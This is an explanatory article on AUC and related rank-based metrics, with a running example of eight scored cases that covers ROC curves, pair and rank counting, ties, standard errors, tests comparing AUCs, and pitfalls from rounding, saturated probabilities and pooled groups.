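# AUC and other rank-based metrics: why only the ordering of classifier scores matters

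## Scores, thresholds and the ROC curve

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC, also called AUROC or the c-statistic) measures how well a classifier separates cases that have some property from cases that don't, such as spam from legitimate emails or malignant from benign ovarian tumours. It is widely used in medicine and machine learning. AUC ranges from 0 to 1 and equals the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen case with the property above a randomly chosen case without it. Since AUC depends only on which case scores higher, a classifier can have an excellent AUC even if its scores should not be read as probabilities.

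*LxCIM* (Brogueira and Figueiredo, 2025) traces the name ROC to work on radar receivers during the Second World War. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (Krupinski, 2017) dates the method to the early 1950s, when it was used to evaluate radar operators watching for aircraft and missiles. According to the magazine Acoustics Today (2021), Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall of the University of Michigan's Electronic Defense Group wrote mathematical papers on ideal signal detectors in that decade, and their colleague Spike Tanner applied the ideas to psychology. Lee Lusted introduced ROC analysis into medicine in the 1960s, after radiologists comparing four imaging techniques for tuberculosis screening had disagreed so much with each other and with their own earlier readings that no technique could be shown to be best.

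### From a score to a decision

Most classifiers don't directly decide whether a case has a given property, but give it a score that is higher the more likely it is to have the property. Cases with the property are called positive, even when the property is unwelcome, as with a malignant tumour, and cases without it are negative. The score may be a probability between 0 and 1, but it need not be, and a person can assign it instead of a machine. In the experiments Krupinski describes, people rate images on a six-step scale from definitely absent to definitely present, and these ratings also work as scores.

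Acting on a score requires a threshold. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) classify a case as positive if its score is at or above the threshold, while Brogueira and Figueiredo require the score to be strictly above it. The two rules differ only when a score equals the threshold.

A classifier scores eight cases, four positive and four negative. The positive cases score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and the negative cases score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Nothing so far justifies reading these scores as probabilities, even though they look like them. With the threshold at 0.5, the classifier labels four cases positive and the other four negative, and each case has one of four possible outcomes.

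| | Flagged (0.5 or higher) | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive cases | 3 true positives (0.9, 0.8, 0.6) | 1 false negative (0.4) | 4 |
| Negative cases | 1 false positive (0.7) | 3 true negatives (0.3, 0.2, 0.1) | 4 |

Two rates summarise the table. The true positive rate, or TPR, is the share of positive cases that the classifier flags, and the false positive rate, or FPR, is the share of negative cases that it flags:

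TPR = true positives / all positive cases = 3/4 = 0.75

FPR = false positives / all negative cases = 1/4 = 0.25

Machine-learning papers often call the TPR recall, and medical papers call it sensitivity. Medical papers also tend to report specificity, which is 1 minus the FPR, instead of the FPR. The pair of rates that a threshold produces is called an operating point. At a threshold of 0.5, this classifier's operating point is an FPR of 0.25 and a TPR of 0.75.

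Prevalence is the share of all cases that are positive. Here it is 4/8, or 0.5, which makes the arithmetic easy but is much higher than in most screening problems. Prevalence affects how many of a classifier's flags are correct, even when its TPR and FPR stay the same. In *Performance metrics in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) give an example with 1,000 test cases, of which 100 are positive. Their classifier has a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.1, so it correctly flags 80 of the 100 positive cases and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 negative ones. Fewer than half of its flags are correct. With both rates held fixed, they find that the share of flags that are correct (the precision) falls from 0.889 when half the cases are positive to 0.008 when one in a thousand is. Changing the prevalence does not in itself change the TPR or FPR, because the TPR is calculated only from positive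 cases and the FPR only from negative ones.

### Moving the threshold

The choice of 0.5 was arbitrary. A ROC curve plots the TPR on the vertical axis against the FPR on the horizontal axis as the threshold moves through all values. The eight cases produce only nine operating points, because the flagged cases change only when the threshold passes a score. For instance, any threshold above 0.4 and up to 0.6 flags the same four cases as 0.5. The last column of the table gives the accuracy, the share of the eight cases that the classifier gets right.

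| Threshold | Case that this threshold adds | FPR | TPR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.9 | none | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | positive | 0 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| 0.8 | positive | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | negative | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| 0.6 (or 0.5) | positive | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.4 | positive | 0.25 | 1 | 0.875 |
| 0.3 | negative | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | negative | 0.75 | 1 | 0.625 |
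| 0.1 | negative | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The curve begins in the bottom left corner, where the threshold is so high that the classifier flags nothing. Lowering the threshold to 0.9 and then to 0.8 flags two positive cases, so the curve rises straight up the left edge to half its height. The next score, 0.7, belongs to a negative case, so the curve moves one step to the right. The positive cases at 0.6 and 0.4 then move it up two more steps to the top. Only negative cases remain, so the curve follows the top edge for three steps to the top right corner, where the classifier flags everything.

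Each positive case moves the curve up by 1/4 and each negative case moves it right by 1/4, because there are four of each. In a larger set with 100 positive and 900 negative cases, the steps would be 1/100 up and 1/900 to the right. Drawing the curve therefore requires only the labels sorted by score, which here are positive, positive, negative, positive, positive, negative, negative, negative. The scores matter only for sorting the cases. The curve would be the same if the top case had scored 0.99 or 0.81 instead of 0.9.

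If every positive case outscored every negative one, the ROC curve would go straight up the left edge to the top left corner and then straight across, and some threshold would classify every case correctly. The curve for the eight cases falls short of this only because one negative case, at 0.7, scores higher than two positive ones. If the scores had nothing to do with the labels, any threshold would flag about the same share of positive and negative cases, and the curve would stay near the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. AUC is the area under the curve, which equals the share of positive-negative pairs in which the positive case has the higher score.

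The threshold does not appear on either axis of the ROC curve. Someone who has only the curve can see that this classifier can catch all the positive cases at an FPR of 0.25, but not that doing so requires a threshold of 0.4. A threshold of 0.5 does worse on these cases, with the same false positive and one more miss, but finding this out required the labels of all eight cases.

### Three questions about the same scores

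A set of scores can be judged on whether it puts the cases in the right order, whether its numbers are right as probabilities, and whether it leads to good decisions at the threshold in use. Scores that do well on one of these can do poorly on another, and this happens more often than a newcomer would expect. Brogueira and Figueiredo sort the metrics for binary classifiers into three corresponding families. Rank-based metrics use only the order of the scores, probabilistic metrics treat each score as a probability, and categorical metrics use only the final decisions.

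Rank-based metrics, of which AUC is the most used, depend only on the order of the scores. They measure discrimination, which is how well the scores separate positive from negative cases, whatever their scale. In the example, the only case out of order is the negative one at 0.7.

Scores are calibrated as probabilities if they match how often the outcome occurs, so about 80% of the cases given 0.8 should turn out positive. Rank-based metrics cannot detect poor calibration. Baygin and colleagues built three versions of one set of probabilities, all with an AUC of 0.825, and measured the calibration slope of each. Well-calibrated probabilities have a slope near 1. A lower slope means that the probabilities are too extreme, and a higher one that they are not extreme enough. The three slopes were 2.08, 1.04 and 0.52, so only the second version had roughly the right spread. Calibration measures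 such as the slope assess calibration alone, while log loss and the Brier score, which penalise a probability by how far it lies from the actual outcome, reflect both calibration and discrimination.

The quality of decisions at one threshold shows up in metrics computed from the four outcomes. Accuracy is the most familiar. By the count in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025), more than half of the binary-classification papers at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, and FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, use it. The same paper argues that accuracy is justified only when the two kinds of error cost the same, which in medicine they almost never do. Accuracy also leans on prevalence:

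accuracy = prevalence × TPR + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − FPR)

For the eight cases at a threshold of 0.5, accuracy is 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.75. But if only 1% of cases are positive, a rule that never flags anything has a TPR and FPR of 0 and an accuracy of 0.99. When one kind of error does more harm than the other, a measure has to include that difference. Net benefit, for example, counts true positives and subtracts false positives weighted by the harm they do.

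Metrics of this kind also ignore how far a score lies from the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the negative case scored 0.7 counts as one false positive, and it would still count as one if its score were 0.51 or 0.99. But a score of 0.51 would improve the ranking by placing the case below the positive case at 0.6, while a score of 0.99 would place it above every positive case.

Van Calster and colleagues give an example in which a model keeps its AUC but its decision threshold becomes useless. ADNEX estimates, before surgery, the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, and a common recommendation is to perform advanced rather than conservative surgery when the estimate reaches 10%. Tested on 894 women, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour, the model had an AUC of 0.91. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would not change the order of the women, so the AUC would still be 0.91.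 But no estimate could then exceed 1%, and the 10% rule would advise against advanced surgery for every woman, including those almost certain to have cancer. Dividing the scores of the eight cases by 100 likewise leaves their ROC curve unchanged, but it lowers the highest score to 0.009, so a threshold of 0.5 flags none of them.

Scores can also be perfectly calibrated as probabilities but useless for telling one case from another. This would happen if a classifier gave all eight cases a score of 0.5, since half of them are positive.

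Because no single number covers all this, *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) proposes plotting three graphs side by side. The ROC curve shows discrimination. A reliability diagram shows calibration by plotting how often the event happened against the forecast probability. A Murphy diagram plots the average loss from acting on the forecast at each possible threshold, for a decision maker whose losses from false alarms and misses make that threshold the right one. The paper applies the three graphs to four agencies' day-ahead forecasts of solar flares in 2016 and 2017. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's forecast had the best discrimination and was well calibrated. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecast had the weakest discrimination, but its Brier score (lower is better) was 0.184, against 0.193 for Trinity College Dublin's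 forecast. The Dublin forecast ordered the days better, but its probabilities were too high. At a threshold of 0.5, the two forecasts misclassified nearly the same share of days, 27.3% and 27.5%.

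## How AUC is computed from the ordering of the scores

The area under the ROC curve for the eight cases is 0.875. Counting pairs of cases or adding up ranks gives the same number without drawing the curve.

### Areas, pairs and ranks

The region under the curve consists of four columns, one for each negative case, each 1/4 wide. Each column's height is the share of positive cases that score above that negative case. Two of the four positive cases score above 0.7, so the column for the negative case at 0.7 has a height of 0.5. All four score above 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so the other three columns have a height of 1.

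AUC = 1/4 × (0.5 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 0.875

AUC can instead be computed by counting pairs. Matching every positive case with every negative case gives 4 × 4 = 16 pairs, and AUC is the fraction in which the positive case has the higher score. The positive cases at 0.9 and 0.8 outscore all four negative cases, and those at 0.6 and 0.4 outscore all but the one at 0.7. That makes 4 + 4 + 3 + 3 = 14 pairs in the right order, so the AUC is 14/16 = 0.875.

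The two results agree because both give the fraction of pairs in which the positive case has the higher score. The ROC plot can be divided into 16 squares, with a column for each negative case (highest score on the left) and a row for each positive case (highest score at the bottom). Each square has an area of 1/16 and stands for one pair. A square lies under the curve exactly when the positive case in its pair has the higher score, because the curve then climbs past the square's row before reaching its column.

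Ranks make the counting quicker. If the eight scores are ranked from 1 (lowest) to 8 (highest), the rank of a positive case is the number of cases, positive and negative, at or below it. *A Simple Generalisation of the Area Under the ROC Curve* (Hand and Till, 2001) subtracts the positive cases from this number, which leaves the number of negative cases that the positive case outscores.

| Score of positive case | Rank among all eight | Positive cases at or below it | Negative cases below it |
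|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 24 | 10 | 14 |

The third column always runs 1, 2, 3 and so on, so its total depends only on the number of positive cases. With m positive cases, n negative cases and R for the sum of the positive cases' ranks, the general formula is

AUC = (R − m(m + 1)/2) / (m × n)

For the eight cases this is (24 − 10)/16 = 0.875.

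Counting every pair gets slow for large data sets. A million cases of which 100,000 are positive form 90 billion pairs, while sorting a million scores takes only about 20 million comparisons. After sorting, one pass through the cases is enough:

1. Go through the cases from the lowest score to the highest, keeping a count of the negative cases so far.
2. At each positive case, add the current count to a running total.
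3. At the end, divide the total by m × n.

In order from lowest to highest score, the eight cases are negative, negative, negative, positive, positive, negative, positive, positive. The four positives have 3, 3, 4 and 4 negatives below them, for a total of 14 again.

### Half credit for ties

When a positive and a negative case have the same score, the pair is neither right nor wrong, and it counts as half:

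AUC = (pairs with the positive case higher + ½ × tied pairs) / (m × n)

Suppose the negative case at 0.7 had scored 0.6 instead, the same as one of the positive cases. Then 14 pairs would be in the right order, one would be tied and one would be in the wrong order, so the AUC would be 14.5/16, or about 0.906. The rank formula gives the same answer if tied cases share the average of their ranks. Here the two cases at 0.6 occupy ranks 5 and 6, so each gets 5.5 and the positive ranks add up to 24.5. No threshold can flag one of the two cases without the other, so the ROC curve follows the diagonal of one small square, and half of that square lies under the curve.

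*Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (Gneiting and Walz, 2021) describes half credit for a tied pair as breaking the tie at random, since a coin toss would rank the positive case higher half of the time. A classifier that gives every case the same score therefore has an AUC of 0.5.

How ties are counted matters most when people assign the scores on a short scale. In an example from Hanley and McNeil (1982), *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, one reader rated CT images of 109 patients on five steps from definitely normal to definitely abnormal. The 51 abnormal and 58 normal images form 2,958 pairs. The abnormal image has the higher rating in 2,487 of them, and 310 are ties. Counting each tie as half a success gives an AUC of (2,487 + 155)/2,958 = 0.893. Counting the ties as errors would lower it to 0.841, and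 counting them as full successes would raise it to 0.946.

A short scale also tends to make the AUC a little too low. When Hanley and McNeil fitted a smooth curve to the same ratings, assuming that the reader's underlying suspicion followed a normal distribution in each group, the area was 0.911. They attributed the difference to the coarse scale.

### Why a change of scale leaves AUC unchanged

Every formula so far uses the scores only to decide which of two cases ranks higher. A strictly increasing transformation of the scores preserves their order and any ties, so it leaves the ROC curve and the AUC unchanged. Gneiting and Walz list this invariance among the key properties of ROC curves.

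Applying a strictly increasing function f to every score leaves the AUC unchanged. Let a and b be the scores of a positive and a negative case. If a > b, then f(a) > f(b); if a < b, then f(a) < f(b); and if a = b, then f(a) = f(b). Each pair therefore keeps its credit of 1, 0 or ½, and the AUC is the average of these credits.

Applying a strictly increasing function f to the scores doesn't change the ROC curve, because the original and new scores have the same operating points. A threshold t on the original scores flags every case with a score s ≥ t. The threshold f(t) on the new scores flags the same cases, since f(s) ≥ f(t) exactly when s ≥ t. So each operating point of the original scores is also an operating point of the new ones. The converse also holds. If a threshold on the new scores flags any cases, we can flag the same cases by using the lowest original score among them as the threshold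 on the original scores. If it flags none, a threshold above the highest original score also flags none.

Squaring the eight scores and dividing them by ten are both strictly increasing transformations. Squaring is one only because no score is below zero.

| Case | Score | Score squared | Score divided by ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| positive | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.08 |
| negative | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.07 |
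| positive | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| positive | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| negative | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| negative | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| negative | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The labels appear in the same order in every column, so the AUC is 0.875 for all three sets of scores. Each set can catch all the positive cases at an FPR of 0.25, but the threshold needed is 0.4 for the original scores, 0.16 for the squared scores and 0.04 for the scores divided by ten. Keeping the threshold at 0.5 would flag four, two and zero cases respectively. Log loss and the Brier score also change, because they compare the score values with the outcomes.

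AUC depends only on the ordering of the scores, so the scores don't have to be probabilities. The documentation for *roc_auc_score*, a function in the Python library scikit-learn, has one example that uses predicted probabilities and another that uses the raw decision values of a ridge classifier, which are not probabilities.

No strictly increasing adjustment can repair a poor ranking, because it leaves the order of the scores unchanged. *proxymate* (Darmon, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that Meta uses to check whether a quick substitute measure can stand in for one that is slow or costly to obtain. The tool checks discrimination, which it measures by AUC for yes-or-no outcomes, separately from calibration. It offers several corrections for poor calibration that need no retraining, but none for poor discrimination, where the paper recommends replacing the substitute or retraining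 the model.

### AUC uses less than the full ordering

If the positive cases at 0.9 and 0.8 swapped scores, the ordering of the eight cases would change but the AUC would not, because every comparison between a positive and a negative case would come out as before. Swapping the scores of any two positive cases, or any two negative cases, also leaves the AUC unchanged, even if they are not neighbours in the ordering. Swapping the scores of a positive case and a neighbouring negative case changes the AUC by 1/16 in these eight cases.

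Eight cases can be ordered in 40,320 ways without ties. Since the ROC curve depends only on the sequence of labels, these orderings produce just 70 different curves, which have only 17 different AUC values, from 0/16 to 16/16. Two of the curves have an AUC of 0.875. One is the curve of the running example, in which a negative case outscores two positive ones. In the other, a positive case scores below two negative ones, so the labels from the top are positive, positive, positive, negative, negative, positive, negative, negative. This second curve reaches a TPR of 0.75 without any false positives, compared with 0.5 for the running example, but it reaches a TPR of 1 only at an FPR of 0.5, compared with 0.25 for the running example.

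AUC does not increase when a classifier ranks a very serious positive case above a mild one, since both have the same label. Gneiting and Walz developed the coefficient of predictive ability to measure performance on outcomes with more than two levels, such as survival time in days. For an outcome with only two levels, it equals the AUC.

### Mann-Whitney U, Somers' D and the Gini coefficient

Statisticians counted pairs this way before AUC became popular. The Mann-Whitney test, also called the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, checks whether values in one group tend to be higher than those in another. Its statistic U is the number of pairs in which the value from the first group is higher, counting each tie as half. For the eight cases, U is 14, and in general AUC = U/(m × n).

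Hanley and McNeil brought this link to radiologists, crediting Bamber (1975) with noticing it. They also connect AUC to a psychology experiment in which an observer receives two stimuli, one containing a signal and one containing only noise, and has to choose the one with the signal. Green and Swets had shown in the 1960s that the share of correct choices equals the area under the observer's ROC curve. A radiologist who rates images one at a time therefore supplies the same information as one who compares them in pairs, but rating needs fewer images. Hanley and McNeil found that a paired experiment would need about 200 images to match the precision of 109 rated CT images.

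Somers' D and a classifier's Gini coefficient (not the one that measures income inequality) both equal 2 × AUC − 1, so they run from −1 to 1, with 0 for a score that ranks no better than chance. Somers' D is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, which is (14 − 2)/16 = 0.75 for the eight cases. The Gini coefficient is twice the area between the ROC curve and the diagonal, which is 2 × (0.875 − 0.5) = 0.75. A published Gini coefficient of 0.6 means an AUC of 0.8.

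Hand and Till give a further interpretation, in terms of accuracy. If someone picks a case at random and uses its score as the threshold, the expected accuracy is

average accuracy = ½ × (p² + (1 − p)²) + 2p(1 − p) × AUC

where p is the prevalence. With a prevalence of 0.5, this is 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.875 = 0.6875. Setting the threshold at each of the eight scores in turn gives accuracies of 0.625, 0.75, 0.625, 0.75, 0.875, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5, and their average is indeed 0.6875.

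### AUC values of 0.5 and below

If the scores are unrelated to the labels, a positive case is as likely to score below a negative one as above it, and the AUC is 0.5 on average. In any one sample, it can be higher or lower.

An AUC well below 0.5 means that the scores contain information but rank the cases in the wrong direction. Reversing the order of the cases turns every right pair into a wrong one and vice versa, so an AUC of A becomes 1 − A. Negating all eight scores would give an AUC of 0.125. The cause can be a coding mistake, such as mixing up the two labels, or a measurement whose low values indicate the positive class. In a clinical trial on a liver disease, patients with lower levels of bilirubin in their blood were more likely to survive four years, so Gneiting and Walz reverse the scale before computing the AUC for survival.

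Prior knowledge or separate data should determine whether higher or lower scores indicate the positive class. Reversing the scores whenever the test AUC is below 0.5 makes useless scores look informative. With four positive and four negative cases, random scores would then have an average AUC of 0.675 rather than 0.5.

### The standard error of an AUC

The AUC on a test set estimates the classifier's AUC on the whole population of cases, and the estimate can be far off when the test set is small. The 16 pairs in the running example are not independent, because each case appears in four of them. Both wrong pairs involve the negative case scored 0.7, so leaving that case out of the sample would remove both.

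The formula that Hanley and McNeil use for the standard error takes this overlap into account. Writing A for the AUC,

SE = √( [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q1 − A²) + (n − 1)(Q2 − A²)] / (m × n) )

Q1 is the probability that two random positive cases both outscore a random negative case, and Q2 is the probability that a random positive case outscores two random negative cases. These depend on how the scores are distributed, but Hanley and McNeil found that the standard error barely changes from one plausible distribution to another. They therefore suggest the values for exponentially distributed scores, which need only the AUC:

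Q1 = A/(2 − A) and Q2 = 2A²/(1 + A)

For the eight cases, Q1 is 0.778, Q2 is 0.817 and the standard error is 0.137. Treating the 16 pairs as independent would give 0.083, which is much too small.

The usual 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from 0.61 to 1.14 here, although no AUC can exceed 1. The eight cases give about as much information as six independent pairs, of which fewer than one would be in the wrong order. Hanley and McNeil recommend an asymmetric interval when fewer than five would be in the wrong order, so their recommendation applies here.

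The bootstrap avoids the symmetric formula by drawing many new samples from the original cases, with replacement, and computing the AUC of each. Drawing four positive and four negative cases each time from the running example gives AUCs with a standard deviation of 0.136, and the middle 95% of them run from 0.5 to 1. With only eight cases, we cannot rule out that the classifier is useless or that it is perfect. The exact Mann-Whitney test leads to a similar conclusion. If the scores had nothing to do with the labels, all 70 label sequences would be equally likely, and 4 of them have an AUC of 0.875 or more, so a useless classifier would do this well 5.7% of the time.

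Halving the standard error takes about four times as many cases. If the AUC stayed at 0.875, the formula would give a standard error of 0.064 with 16 positive and 16 negative cases and 0.025 with 100 of each. The size of the rarer class matters most. Adding 800 negative cases to a test set of 100 positive and 100 negative cases lowers the standard error only from 0.025 to 0.023, while the same 1,000 cases split evenly between the classes would give 0.011.

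Another common estimate of the standard error comes from DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson (1988), *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves*. The method computes the share of negative cases that each positive case outscores, and the share of positive cases that outscore each negative case. For the eight cases, the positive shares are 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.75, with a variance of 0.0208, and the negative shares are 0.5, 1, 1 and 1, with a variance of 0.0625. Dividing each variance by the number of cases in its class and adding the results gives 0.0208, whose square root is a standard error of 0.144. Three quarters of the sum comes from the negative cases, because only half of the positive cases outscore the negative case at 0.7, while all of them outscore the other three.

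Cleves (2002), in *Comparative assessment of three common algorithms for estimating the variance*, tested the Hanley-McNeil and DeLong formulas, along with an older one by Bamber, on simulated data with 10 to 150 cases per class. With continuous scores and at least 25 cases per class, all three came close to the true standard error. In smaller samples they tended to underestimate it, especially when the classifier separated the classes well. With only a few possible scores, the Hanley-McNeil formula usually overestimated it, and the other two did better.

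The formulas and the bootstrap all fail when the sample AUC is exactly 1. If the negative case at 0.7 had scored 0.35, every pair would be in the right order, every resample would have an AUC of 1, and each method would give a standard error of zero. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar problem for simple proportions such as accuracy. When the sample is small and the proportion is high, bootstrap intervals contain the true value less often than they should. To correct this, the paper adds a few artificial observations, called pseudo-counts, before resampling.

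### Testing whether two AUCs differ

Two classifiers usually score the same test cases, and their errors tend to coincide because some cases are hard for both. The variance of the difference between their AUCs is

Var(A1 − A2) = Var(A1) + Var(A2) − 2 × Cov(A1, A2)

so the more the errors coincide, the smaller a difference the test can detect. Suppose a second classifier gives the eight cases the same scores as the first, except that the negative case at 0.7 gets 0.5. Its AUC is 15/16, or 0.9375, which is 0.0625 higher. If the two AUCs came from separate sets of cases, the standard error of the difference would be 0.169. DeLong's method takes the covariance into account and gives 0.088. The difference is still only 0.7 standard errors, far from the 1.96 that conventional significance requires.

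Comparing the AUCs of two classifiers on separate test sets requires many cases. Hanley and McNeil calculated that a one-sided test at the 5% level needs 176 positive and 176 negative cases for each classifier to have an 80% probability of detecting a difference between true AUCs of 0.825 and 0.9.

The bootstrap can also test the difference between two AUCs. The R package *pROC* (Robin, Turck and colleagues, 2011) draws 2,000 resamples by default, computes both AUCs on each, and uses the standard deviation of the 2,000 differences as the standard error of the observed difference. DeLong's test is faster, but it cannot handle smoothed curves or the area under only part of a curve. Robin, Turck and colleagues smoothed the ROC curve of a neurological scale in three ways and compared each result with the original. Fitting normal distributions lowered the AUC by 5.1 percentage points (p = 0.0006).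 Density smoothing lowered it by only 1.5 points, but the p-value was smaller (0.0000006) because that curve varied more closely with the original from one resample to the next. Binormal smoothing raised the AUC by 2.4 points, which was not a significant change (p = 0.3).

DeLong's test assumes that both classifiers are already trained and that the test cases were not used to train them. Chen, Samuelson and colleagues (2013), in *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers*, simulated this situation with two equally good classifiers, and the test wrongly found a difference in about 5% of trials, the intended rate. Other researchers had reported that the test hardly ever found a difference, but they had scored the models on the data used to train them.

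Cross-validation causes the opposite error. In 10-fold cross-validation, researchers divide the data into ten parts and score each part with a model trained on the other nine. The ten models share most of their training data, so their results are not independent. *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied DeLong's test to cross-validated scores from pairs of models built to be equally good on average. The difference was significant in 21% of comparisons instead of 5%. Repeating the cross-validation 30 times, which researchers often do to get more stable estimates, raised this to 77%, because the test treated the repeated scores as new cases.

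## Which changes leave AUC unchanged and which do not

Rescaling scores leaves AUC unchanged only if the same strictly increasing function is applied to every case. Ordinary steps in an evaluation often break one of these conditions. Rounding turns unequal scores into ties, and merging the output of several models puts scores from different scales into one ranking. Adding or removing test cases can also change AUC, even if every score stays the same, because it changes which pairs are compared.

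### Rounding and other sources of ties

A common mistake is to compute AUC from a classifier's yes/no decisions instead of its scores. At a threshold of 0.5, three of the four positive cases and one of the four negative cases get a 1, and the others get a 0. Of the 16 pairs, 9 are in the right order, 6 are tied and 1 is in the wrong order, so the AUC drops from 0.875 to (9 + 3)/16 = 0.75. AUC software usually accepts 0s and 1s as scores, so it gives no error. A ROC curve with a single corner is a sign of this mistake.

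The result is the balanced accuracy, which is the average of the TPR and 1 − FPR. Yes/no decisions have only one operating point between the two ends of the ROC curve, and the area under the straight lines that join it to the ends is

AUC of yes/no decisions = (TPR + 1 − FPR)/2

This number depends on the threshold. For the eight cases, it is 0.625 at a threshold of 0.9, 0.75 at 0.5, and 0.875 at 0.4.

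Coarse grades have the same effect to a lesser degree. Each new tie between a positive and a negative case subtracts half a pair from the count of correctly ordered pairs if the two were in the right order, and adds half a pair if they were in the wrong order.

| Scores used | Positive cases | Negative cases | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.7, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.875 |
| Five grades, two scores to a grade | 5, 4, 3, 2 | 4, 2, 1, 1 | 0.8125 |
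| Three grades, with cuts at 0.4 and 0.8 | 3, 3, 2, 2 | 2, 1, 1, 1 | 0.9375 |
| Yes/no at 0.5 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.75 |

The three grades raise the AUC because they hide the classifier's only error, the negative case at 0.7. On a large test set, where a higher score normally means a larger share of positives, coarser grades lower the AUC.

Language models that act as judges often answer on a ten-point scale, and many use only a few of the grades. Suppose a judge rates texts for policy violations and gives only the grades 2, 8 and 9.

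| Grade | Share of positive cases | Share of negative cases |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 50% | 10% |
| 8 | 40% | 30% |
| 2 | 10% | 60% |

The positive case has the higher grade in 69% of pairs, and 23% of pairs are tied, so the AUC is 0.69 + 0.23/2 = 0.805. A finer scale that kept the order of the grades could give an AUC anywhere from 0.69 to 0.92, depending on how it ordered the tied pairs. If the software reports the model's probability for each grade, using the probability-weighted average grade as the score breaks most of the ties.

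*Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) uses AUC to measure how well a classifier's confidence separates its correct predictions from its mistakes. Histogram binning lowered this AUC. The method sorts confidences into bins, ten for example, and creates ties by giving every case in a bin the same value. Isotonic regression, another recalibration method, also creates ties.

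Ties can also arise without rounding. *When, Not How Much* (Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) tested 12 forecasting models on series that are mostly zeros, such as the daily sales of single products, and ranked future days by how likely they were to have any sales. Seven of the models output the median of their forecast distribution. The median is zero whenever the chance of a sale is below 50%, so days with a 1% and a 49% chance can both get a forecast of zero. For most of these models, averaging the predicted quantiles instead of taking the median improved the ranking.

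### Probabilities that saturate at 1

Neural networks usually compute raw scores called logits and then convert them to probabilities. With two classes and a single logit z, the probability of the positive class is 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Mathematically, this function is strictly increasing, but computers store only a limited number of digits. The computed probability is exactly 1 once z exceeds about 8 in 16-bit arithmetic, 17 in 32-bit and 37 in 64-bit. Cases with logits of 20 and 30 therefore tie in 32-bit arithmetic.

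*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) measured this effect in image classifiers, again using the top probability to separate correct predictions from mistakes. Storing the logits in 16-bit precision made the ranking substantially worse. Even at the standard 32 bits, rounding lowered the AUC of a vision transformer by 9% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The paper recommends converting the logits to 64-bit precision or dividing them by a constant before computing probabilities.

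Another remedy is to rank cases by the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which rise with p but have no upper limit. The log-odds have to come from the logits, since a p already rounded to 1 has lost the information. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) used them to choose between image crops that all had a probability of 100%. With several classes, the log-odds of class c are

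log(p/(1 − p)) = z_c − log(sum of e^(z_i) over all other classes i)

Floating-point numbers are spaced much more closely near 0 than near 1, so reversing scores by computing 1 − p can create ties too. *Auditing Collector-Generated Graduation Labels on Pump.fun* (Kamat, 2026) checked an AUC calculation by reversing the scores and testing whether the two AUCs added up to 1. With 1 − p as the reversed score, the sum was off by 0.03 because many probabilities were so close to 0 that rounding made their 1 − p values equal. Using −p instead removed the discrepancy.

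A full reversal is easy to undo, but reversing only some of the cases does more damage. This happens when a judge gives a verdict with its confidence in that verdict, and someone uses the confidence as the score. Suppose the classifier in the running example reported its confidence in its decision at a threshold of 0.5. The positive cases would get 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6, and the negative cases 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, for an AUC of 0.375. To avoid this, the score for every case with a negative verdict should be 1 minus the confidence.

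### Scores from different groups

Suppose group X has a positive case scored 0.9 and a negative case scored 0.6, and group Y has a positive case scored 0.5 and a negative case scored 0.2. Each group has an AUC of 1. Pooling them gives four positive-negative pairs, of which three are in the right order, so the pooled AUC is 0.75.

| | Negative case from X (0.6) | Negative case from Y (0.2) |
|---|---|---|
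| Positive case from X (0.9) | right | right |
| Positive case from Y (0.5) | wrong | right |

Adding 0.3 to both scores in group Y raises the pooled AUC to 1. This transformation is strictly increasing, but it applies to only half of the cases, so it changes how they rank against the other half.

Sudjianto and Liu (2025), in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*, give the general rule. The pooled AUC is a weighted average of the AUCs for every combination of a group of positives and a group of negatives:

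pooled AUC = sum over i and j of w_ij × AUC_ij

AUC_ij compares the positive cases of group i with the negative cases of group j, and w_ij is that combination's share of all pairs. In the example each weight is 1/4, and the AUCs are 1, 1, 0 and 1.

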